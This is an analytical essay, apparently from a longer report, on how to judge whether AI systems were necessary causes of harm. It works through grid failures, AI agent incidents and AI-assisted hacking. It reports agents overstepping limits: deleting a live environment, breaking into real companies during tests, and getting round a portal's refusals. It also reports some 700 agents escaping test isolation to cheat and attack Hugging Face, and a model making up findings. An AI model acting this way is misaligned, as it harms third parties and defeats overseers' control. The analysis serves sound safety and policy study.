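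Under the OECD's definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The relay seems to fall outside this definition, since engineers had specified exactly which readings should open the line. The state estimator is harder to classify because it infers the condition of the grid from imperfect measurements, but uses equations that engineers chose. Read broadly, the definition covers the state estimator and perhaps the pattern-matching part of CrowdStrike's sensor. Both are ordinary software if an AI system must have derived its rule from data, as a narrow reading requires.

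Even the narrow reading has no sharp boundary. An alarm for an overheating line could work in four ways. In the first, an engineer sets it to sound at 95% of the line's rated load. In the second, a program picks the percentage that would have given the best warning over the past ten years. The third uses a formula, fitted to the same records, that also accounts for wind and air temperature. The fourth is a neural network, trained on readings from the whole region, whose alarms nobody can easily explain. Most people would call the first automation and the fourth AI. The second already gets its rule from data, but that rule is a single number any engineer could check.

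If a definition of AI includes every automatic control device, from simple relays up, "AI-caused" will cover decades of failures unrelated to recent AI, and forecasters will have trouble telling whether the new technology has changed anything. If it includes only neural networks, a company could avoid the label by using a simpler model that makes the same mistakes. Investigators can reduce both problems by recording which component made the decision and where its rule came from (a person wrote it, a program fitted it to data, or both). Readers with broad or narrow definitions could then classify the same failure without reopening the investigation.

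### Replacing one part with AI

Suppose a trained model had made one of the decisions in each failure. The baseline in the table is what the people or software the model replaced would have done.

| Failure | What changes | Without the model | Was the AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A model that filters alarms hides the loss of the first line | The operators see the alarm | Probably, if they would have acted on it |
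| 2003 | The filter works, but the server that displays its alarms stalls | The alarms stop anyway | No |
| 2024 | A model writes the rule that needs the 21st input | An engineer writes the same rule | No |
| 2024 | A model sends the update to every machine at once | Staff send it to a few machines first | Yes for the scale of the outage, no for the first crashes |
| 2025 | A trained inverter controller starts the first swings | A conventional controller stays stable | Only if the blackout needed those swings |
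| 2025 | A model plans which power stations run and leaves a gap | Dispatchers fill the gap | Uncertain |

In the third row, the baseline is what actually happened. An engineer's rule caused the crash on 19 July, so we know what the company's staff would have done without a model. If a model had written the same rule on the same day, it would not have been a necessary cause. It would be necessary only if we also changed our assumptions about the staff, for instance by supposing that the engineers would have noticed the mismatch while writing the rule themselves. A register that adopted the NESS clause would still list the model, because its rule completed the set of conditions that crashed the machines.

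The row on sending the update to every machine comes closer to a weakness. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first and reaches larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If a model had skipped this procedure when staff would have followed it, 8.5 million machines might have crashed instead of a few thousand. The bug would still be in ordinary software, but the model would be a necessary cause of the catastrophe if the smaller outage would have been below the threshold for one.

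The 2025 dispatch decision is the hardest to judge. According to the Spanish committee, a power station in the south that was scheduled to help control the voltage became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and the grid operator did not replace it. After the swings the next day, the operator called up another station, but it needed an hour and a half to start and the grid collapsed first. If an AI model had made the decision on the 27th and had also not replaced the station, it would have done no worse than the real operator, so it would not have been a necessary cause.

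Now suppose the dispatchers would have been more careful than they really were, with an 80% chance of replacing the station. Replacing it would not have guaranteed a different outcome, because the committee found that the one southern station that was running and able to control voltage behaved visibly differently from the others. If a replacement had a 60% chance of preventing the collapse, the probability that the model's decision was necessary is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The model would have made a worse decision than the people it replaced, on the matter that brought the grid down, but the probability that its decision was necessary would fall just short of "more probable than not".

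## When an AI agent does damage, was the cause the agent or the people who gave it access?

By October 2026, AI agents had deleted or broken into real systems in several well-documented incidents. Each time, a person or company could be blamed for giving the agent too much access or leaving a weak system within its reach. That blame is usually correct, but the agent may still have been a necessary cause, because an agent's action and a human lapse can both be necessary for the same harm.

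### The Amazon outage

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

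Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

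Both accounts can be true, because Amazon's post neither confirms nor denies that Kiro made the deletion. Amazon argues that the AI was incidental, like the make of Smith's car in the first section. That is right only if the outage was likely without an AI agent, and a misconfigured role doesn't make it likely. The role made the deletion possible, but someone or something still had to give the command.

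The natural baseline is a human engineer with the same permissions and the same problem to fix. An engineer who knew that customers were using the service would probably have tried a smaller repair first or asked a colleague. But engineers often delete and rebuild test environments, and a tired one might forget that this environment was live. If one engineer in ten would have made Kiro's choice, the probability that Kiro was necessary is 90%. The AI's involvement would be a coincidence only if nearly all engineers would have made that choice. Amazon's post gives no evidence of how many would have. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon also wrote an internal review of the outage, which might answer the question.

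Amazon's claim that a person could have done the same is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody has suggested that an engineer was about to delete the Cost Explorer environment. In the earlier relay case, the failing relay was a real backup cause because it was seconds away from opening the line.

Amazon's argument would be stronger if it compared rates. Engineers with badly configured roles may cause as many outages per thousand changes as AI agents do. In that case, Kiro could still have been necessary for this outage, but AI would not have made AWS less reliable overall. Amazon's replies do not include the figures needed to test this. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The removal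 could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers, as GeekWire points out, so it has a commercial reason to prefer user error as the explanation.

Those documents concerned Amazon's shopping site, and the company's account of one outage there is a harder case for the test. Replying to that reporting, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that had let one person's error spread too widely.

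"Unrelated" is hard to defend, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice. Whether the tool was necessary is less clear. Without it, the engineer might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake, or might have noticed how old the page was, which is easy to miss when a tool passes on only the conclusion. The missing limits on the spread of errors explain why the outage was large, but not why the engineer made the mistake. If the engineer would have avoided the mistake without the tool, then both the bad advice and the missing limits were necessary for the large outage.

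### Two necessary causes at once

Suppose a harm happens only if an agent acts and has access. Then the action and the access are both necessary causes, and proof that one was necessary is no evidence that the other wasn't.

The probabilities that two causes were each necessary don't have to add up to 100%. In the Amazon outage, the misconfigured role could be 95% likely to have been necessary and Kiro 90% likely, because the two figures come from different imagined situations. To estimate the first, we imagine Kiro with correctly limited permissions, and to estimate the second, we imagine an engineer with Kiro's permissions doing the job. A court dividing damages between two defendants does need shares that add up to 100%, but those are shares of responsibility.

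Sometimes a human decision does make the agent unnecessary. If an engineer told Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro obeyed, the engineer would presumably have deleted it by hand had Kiro not been available. So it matters whether the engineers asked for a repair or a deletion. If the Financial Times' sources are right that Kiro chose the deletion, the engineers had decided only that something needed fixing.

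### A test that was not sealed off

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. In six runs, which made up three incidents, a model had then broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run the tests. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet.

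The open connection was necessary, since the models could not have reached a real company without it, but it was far from sufficient. Only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, so unless almost none of the other runs had an open connection, most runs that had one did no harm.

The models' behaviour also mattered, and the three incidents allow a rough comparison. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was a real company, and it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned correctly that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled experiment, and both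 the exercises and the models differed.

Anthropic also compares Mythos 5 with a human player, and thinks a person going to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. If so, a person in the same misconfigured environment would have stopped, and the model was necessary for the harm to those 15 systems. The answer is probably the same if the comparison is with a more careful model. Comparing with no test at all is less informative, because any model that did damage during a test would then count as necessary, however sensibly it had behaved.

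Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model through a test. This conclusion classifies Anthropic's problem but leaves the but-for question open. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because a connection is easier to fix than a model's judgement. However, Anthropic volunteered that Opus 4.7 had carried on against a company it knew was real, which weakens Anthropic's own reading.

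The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, combines the two explanations, giving the cause as a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments". It is right to combine them, but "malfunction" is an odd description of a model attacking what it has been told is a practice target. The word fits better once the model has recognised that the target is real.

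### A portal that refused

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some of the information, the agent found a way round the refusals, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend", and that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and that OpenAI traced the episode to an internal evaluation.

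The agent's role is easier to establish here than in Anthropic's tests, where people had given the models false information. A human researcher who was denied access to the portal would almost certainly have given up or emailed the department. The portal was old, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Stronger security might have kept the agent out, so the portal's weakness may also have been a necessary cause.

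Two other human failures were not necessary for the break-in. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI told the government nothing until 10 September, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the inquiry will also examine why government systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI's notice came twelve weeks after the break-in, so the delay can't have caused it. Better detection would probably have raised the alarm only once the agent was inside. Either failure could have made the harm worse if the agent had stayed or come back, and both deserve criticism, but an investigator applying the but-for test to the original access should leave them out.

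Much smaller incidents can also have more than one necessary cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a booking but had not approved either step. Without the agent, the user would presumably have waited for bookings to open, but the agent could make the changes only because the booking system had a gap.

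### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both restrictions, left messages for each other on a shared board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

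The agents together were necessary for the attack, since there is no sign that anyone else was planning one. It is much harder to say whether any single agent was necessary. The earlier section on theories of collective causes used an example of 1,000 interchangeable agents, each switching off one battery. The agents at Hugging Face were not interchangeable, because they took on different jobs and built on each other's discoveries.

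The attack would almost certainly have happened without any one ordinary participant. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at its height joined in, and most were following a path that others had opened.

The attack grew out of projects that agents organised on the main message board, but the evidence suggests that if the agent that started the board had not done so, another would have. After an earlier security problem, OpenAI had replaced the server that hosted a previous board, which wiped its messages. New test runs began on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some agents had set up a new board. About five hours later, another agent started the main one without knowing that the other new board existed. Removing any one founder would therefore probably have delayed the board by only hours.

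The best candidate for a necessary cause is the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. Another agent soon repeated its method, but only after seeing it, and copying a method is much easier than discovering one. The timing also suggests the first agent was necessary. It made the discovery early on 11 July, and about 21 hours later a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running, probably because something outside the test shut them down. If a second agent would have needed two days to find its own way in, few agents would have been left to exploit it, but if it would have needed only two hours, the first agent made little difference. The records show what the agents did, but not how close the others were to finding a way in themselves.

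The coordinators may have mattered too, and activity fell sharply when their runs ended. But the drop is weak evidence that they were necessary, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment and the attack had not achieved the agents' goal.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warn that this probably introduced errors they did not catch and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. So the total number of participants is probably more reliable than any account of which agent was necessary to the attack.

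The answer also depends on what counts as one AI system. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If each running copy is a separate system, probably only one or two of them could count as necessary causes. If the research model is the system, the case that it was necessary is much stronger, because its copies drove the main break-in, while the Sol agents repeated one of the methods and copied some private data. A definition that requires "the AI system" to be a necessary cause should therefore specify whether the term means the model or a single copy.

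Some agents on the board refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was clearly unethical, and at times agents took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. These AI systems were present at the event but did not cause it.

### The safeguards that were switched off

The human role in the Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published estimates of what would have happened if it had acted differently. OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do. It later found that the customer version's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

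By the simple formula from the section on baselines, a hundredfold reduction gives a probability of necessity of 99%. That figure applies to one agent's attack, not to the incident as a whole. Suppose 10,000 agents each had a 1% chance of attacking something without the protections, and a 0.01% chance with them. Without the protections, at least one attack was practically certain. With them, we would still expect one attack on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The probability that the lack of protections was necessary for any attack to happen is therefore only about 37%.

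The real incident probably falls between those figures. The agents pooled their work, which OpenAI says let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone. If only a handful of agents had been willing to attempt the break-in, instead of hundreds, they might therefore have failed.

The customer protections may also be the wrong baseline. A test of dangerous abilities is much less useful if the model runs with protections designed to hide those abilities. The realistic alternative was to leave the model unrestrained and watch it closely. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

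An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the security problem in early July did not know about the board or its significance, and the tests resumed. The missing monitoring was probably a necessary cause, but OpenAI's failure to act on earlier warnings is a reason to put the probability well below 99%.

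The test itself was another human contribution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and Wijk and colleagues report that many tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. This may be partly because agents spent longer on hard tasks, whether or not these were impossible. Even so, far fewer agents would probably have looked for ways to cheat if the test had contained no impossible tasks.

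### Sorting the causes

Accident investigators don't expect to find a single cause, and some researchers want the same approach for AI agents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an organisation's habits down to a pilot's mistake. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task and the tools the agent can use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

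Their list of contextual factors includes having more access than a task requires, so the analysis can record both a misconfigured role like Amazon's and the agent's bad decision. They also use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Under that definition, a human mistake in setting up an agent is part of an AI incident.

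The framework produces hypotheses about causes, and it does not test whether each one was necessary. That takes a separate judgement for each factor.

| Incident | Factor | Group | Would the harm have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A misconfigured role | Contextual | Probably not |
| Amazon | Kiro's reported choice to delete the environment | Cognitive | Only if an engineer would have done the same |
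| Anthropic | An open internet connection | Contextual | No |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 carrying on against a real company | Cognitive | Probably some of it |
| Medicare | Working round the portal's refusals | Cognitive | No |
| Hugging Face | Training that rewarded some kinds of cheating | System | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | Tasks that nobody could solve as intended | Contextual | Probably not on that scale |

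Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the groups can overlap. For example, OpenAI's customer instructions would count as a system factor, but leaving them out was a decision about one test. The overlap doesn't affect the last column, which depends only on what happens when we remove the factor. The grouping is more useful for deciding who should fix the problem. Amazon's engineers can narrow a role's permissions, but only a developer can change how a model behaves when a portal refuses it.

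Most of the evidence in the table comes from the companies whose products and staff were involved. METR has asked for independent investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A later section covers what logs and repeat runs could prove in such an investigation.

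### If the harm had been larger

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The accounts describe no deaths or injuries, and nothing in them suggests losses near $1 billion. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor", the Amazon outage affected a tool for tracking bills, and the most serious effect Anthropic identified was access to a few hundred rows of one company's data. The incidents are useful here because they show how human and AI causes combine in real events, and the rules for larger disasters will have to handle such combinations.

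Under the but-for test, a much larger disaster with the same mix of causes would count as AI-caused if the agent's action was necessary, whatever mistakes people had made. Definitions that exclude human negligence, such as the one in the LessWrong post, might not count it.

A negligence exclusion of this kind could rule out almost every disaster an agent causes. An agent can reach a power grid or a hospital network only if somebody gave it access or failed to keep it out, so every such disaster can be blamed on a person, a setting or an unpatched system. A drafter who wants to count these disasters should ask whether the agent's action was necessary for the disaster to happen, and record the human lapse separately.

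## When is sabotage carried out with AI help an AI-caused harm?

A saboteur wants to cause damage, unlike anyone in the agent incidents, and may look for another tool if one fails. Whether AI was necessary for the sabotage therefore depends largely on what he could have done without it and how hard he would have tried. How the law treats his deliberate choice is a separate question.

### A blackout that needed no AI

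On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to more than 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They logged in remotely with genuine credentials and opened the breakers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, found that the attackers had hit three power companies. The companies restored power within a few hours, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*, which quotes E-ISAC's description of the attackers as "highly structured and resourced". In CISA's 2021 update to the ICS-CERT alert, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

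The chatbots that help hackers today did not exist in 2015, so AI is not necessary for this kind of sabotage. But the attack shows only what a state team with money, staff and months to prepare could do. If the same team had repeated it in 2026 with a chatbot's help, the chatbot would probably not have been necessary, because the team had already managed without one. If a lone amateur had carried out the same attack with a chatbot's help, the 2015 attack would be almost no evidence that he could have done it without one.

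### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do most of its hacking. The group wanted information rather than destruction, but the same question arises about what AI added. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says at least 30 organisations were breached, which seems to confuse the targets with the victims.

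Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, the model worked for one to four hours while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes. People still chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and made the final decisions about what to steal.

These percentages don't show whether Claude was necessary. A washing machine does nearly all the work of cleaning a shirt that its owner could have washed by hand. Someone who supplies a stolen password may do 1% of the work in a break-in that would have failed without that password.

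The critics came closer to addressing the but-for question. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said that the techniques were all off the shelf. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and said that existing frameworks and scripting could be similarly efficient.

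Anthropic's account supports some of this. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The account is also hard for others to check, because Anthropic detected the activity through its own monitoring and published no technical indicators, as Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) points out. Anthropic says it shared indicators privately.

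Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, and that humans did the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. A state intelligence service can probably find ten hackers for a target it cares about, so Claude was probably not necessary for the most important break-ins. It may have been necessary for the less important ones, if the service would not have assigned ten people to them.

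### Attacks on water utilities

A case from Mexico is better documented and involved an attacker with fewer resources. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into nine government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records, according to the security company Gambit Security. Live Science attributes the theft to a small group, while Check Point Research attributes it to a single operator. The difference matters here because, without AI, one person could probably have broken into fewer agencies than a small group.

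The attacker also got into the office network of the water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, examined more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* found that the attacker had not set out to reach the control systems, which run the pumps and drains, and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the control systems, judged it a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

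OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) lists the attack as an AI incident because the attackers used AI systems and harm followed. The harm was the compromise of the office network, in which AI was involved. But nobody sabotaged the water supply, so AI cannot have caused sabotage.

If one of the passwords had worked and the attacker had shut down the pumps, the case that AI was a necessary cause would have been unusually strong. According to Dragos, the attacker hadn't planned to touch the water supply and may not have recognised the server, so without Claude he would probably have taken his data and left. The weak login would also have been a necessary cause. Claude's role would have been much larger than the chatbot's in version C of the blackout, where the saboteur already had a plan and wanted help with an email.

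The evidence calls for caution, because an attacker who showed no knowledge of control systems may still have had some, and Dragos sells protection against this kind of attack. But the company also played down the danger, which doesn't help its sales. It said that AI had supplied no new techniques against industrial equipment and that public discussion had in some cases amplified fear and hype. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* likewise emphasises what the AI did without prompting rather than how sophisticated the attack was.

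In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and motors. The warning covers water, energy, chemicals, food and other sectors. The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. If that is right, AI could be a necessary cause of later sabotage. However, the agencies named no attacker, and they described preparation for attacks without reporting any damage.

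A few weeks earlier, attackers had disrupted technology at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). The AI-written scripts are likely linked to that summer's attacks on water systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, but the agencies don't make the connection. The damage in Minnesota was modest. The town of Braham restarted its plant in about 90 minutes, and state officials had no indication that any water was unsafe to drink.

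According to Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota's water*, a Dragos analyst called the pattern of recent attacks "very low-hanging fruit" because they had targeted small utilities whose controllers still had default passwords. Even if investigators find that the attackers used AI, it would be hard to argue that they needed it to get past a default password.

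The two cases suggest that AI is most likely to be necessary when an attacker would fail to break into a target alone but can do so with AI's help. Attackers can break into the weakest targets without AI, while at Monterrey the single password protecting the server was enough to stop an attacker who had it. If models keep improving, the group of targets between these extremes will grow.

### Convenience, speed, scale and skill

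AI can save a saboteur effort or time, let him attack more targets, or supply knowledge he lacks. Investigators should ask which of these it did, because some are much more likely than others to make the AI a necessary cause.

If AI only saved the saboteur effort, it was rarely a necessary cause, because he would usually have put in the extra work and done the same damage without it. The exception is a saboteur who would have given up if the job had taken more effort.

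The time an attacker saves by using AI matters if somebody would otherwise have stopped him. Dragos found that AI had cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. Suppose an intruder needs two days inside a network with AI and fifteen without it, and the company has a 5% chance of noticing him each day. He would go unnoticed 90% of the time with AI and 46% of the time without it. By the formula from the section on baselines, the probability that AI was necessary is 1 − 0.46/0.90, or 49%. With a 1% daily chance of being noticed, the probability would be 12%, and with a 10% chance it would be 75%. So the better defenders are at noticing intruders, the more likely it is that an attacker who succeeded quickly with AI needed it.

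The number of targets matters most when the definition of a catastrophe has a threshold. Suppose a saboteur uses AI to black out ten cities in one night, at a cost of $150 million each, and could have blacked out only two without it. The total is $1.5 billion with AI and $300 million without it, so AI was necessary to reach a $1 billion threshold. It was necessary for only eight of the blackouts, because the other two would have happened anyway. An investigator who looked only at the saboteur's first target might conclude that AI had made no difference.

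AI help is most clearly a necessary cause of sabotage when it supplies knowledge the saboteur needed and lacked. But he might have learned it from manuals, given enough time. In that case the AI saved him time, and the question is again whether he would have given up or been stopped before he learned enough without the AI.

| What AI gave the saboteur | Without AI | When AI was necessary | Nearest real case |
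|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | The same attack with more work | If the extra work would have put him off | Default passwords in Minnesota, if the attackers used AI at all |
| Less time | A slower attack | If someone would have stopped him first | Tool-building at Monterrey |
| More targets | Fewer victims | For the total, or for the extra victims | GTG-1002 and the Mexican agencies |
| Missing knowledge | A failed attack, or none | If he could not have learned it or found help | The control systems at Monterrey, had the attack worked |

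### What a laboratory trial can tell us

Researchers call the extra chance of success that AI gives a person "uplift". Measuring it requires a comparison group that tries the same task without AI, and real attacks have no such group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that included one. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or advice.

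Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. Because this is a ratio of success rates, we can use it in the formula for the probability of necessity.

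| Measure | Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | Probability that AI was necessary for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0 |
| Growing cells, as observed | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 0.24 (0 to 0.57) |
| A typical task, from the model | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.30 (0 to 0.62) |
| Three core tasks, as forecast beforehand | 2.25 | 0.56 |

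The 0.30 means that out of ten novices who succeeded with AI, about three would have failed without it. The last row is based on forecasts by experts and superforecasters, who expected 27% of AI users and 12% of the others to complete the core tasks. If they had been right, a success with AI help would more likely than not have depended on the AI. The trial's best estimate implies that such a success probably didn't depend on the AI, but the interval is wide enough to include both possibilities.

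Uplift does not necessarily multiply over a long plot. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, and the top of their range was 2.35. If uplift did multiply, three tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give 2.86, and a probability of necessity of 0.65. The estimate may be lower partly because the same people tend to do well at every task, with or without AI.

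Random assignment satisfies one of the formula's two assumptions by making the groups alike at the start. The other assumption, that AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded alone, is doubtful here because the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents in one task. Without that assumption, the probability for growing cells could be anywhere from 20% to 65%.

The trial also can't measure how many more people would try to cause harm if they had AI, because it recruits and pays its participants. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack without AI and 10% succeed, while with AI 150 people attempt it and 14.2% succeed. The number of successful attacks rises from 10 to about 21, so the probability that AI was necessary for any one of them is 53%, not the 30% calculated from the success rates alone.

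Hong and colleagues list further limits. The models they tested are now more than a year old. Participants worked on separate, simplified tasks and did not have to equip the laboratory or obtain materials. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, and a figure for a single laboratory task is very different from one for a catastrophe.

I would be even more careful about applying the trial's result to hacking. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because laboratory work depends on seeing how things are done. But when someone hacks a power company's network, the model can do much of the work itself, as Claude did at Monterrey.

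### Could another model or a hired expert have replaced it?

One objection is that a determined saboteur can always find a substitute. If one chatbot refuses, he can use another, and if they all refuse, he can hire a hacker. On this view, AI makes sabotage cheaper but is never necessary for it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, made a similar point about GTG-1002. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group has its own private models, so it was odd to use a large American one whose maker was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. If she is right, they may have needed Claude to get publicity but could have done the spying without it.

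A rival chatbot doesn't count as a substitute because it is also AI (see the section on baselines). The Hong trial makes the right comparison here, because one group could switch freely between three companies' models while the other had no models.

The argument that the saboteur could have hired an expert instead is better, but it shows that AI was unnecessary only if he would have hired one and succeeded. Experts cost money, and they may refuse, cheat him or go to the police. Suppose that a lone attacker would have failed by himself, and that there is a 40% chance he would have looked for an expert, a 50% chance he would then have found one, and a 60% chance the expert would then have succeeded. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that the attack would have happened without AI, so the probability that AI was necessary is 88%. If each of the three chances were 90%, as they might be for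 a state agency, the attack would have happened without AI 73% of the time, and the probability that AI was necessary would fall to 27%.

The trial can't show how much human help would have mattered, because Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post questions online. Their figure of 1.42 is probably too high for an attacker who has an expert friend.

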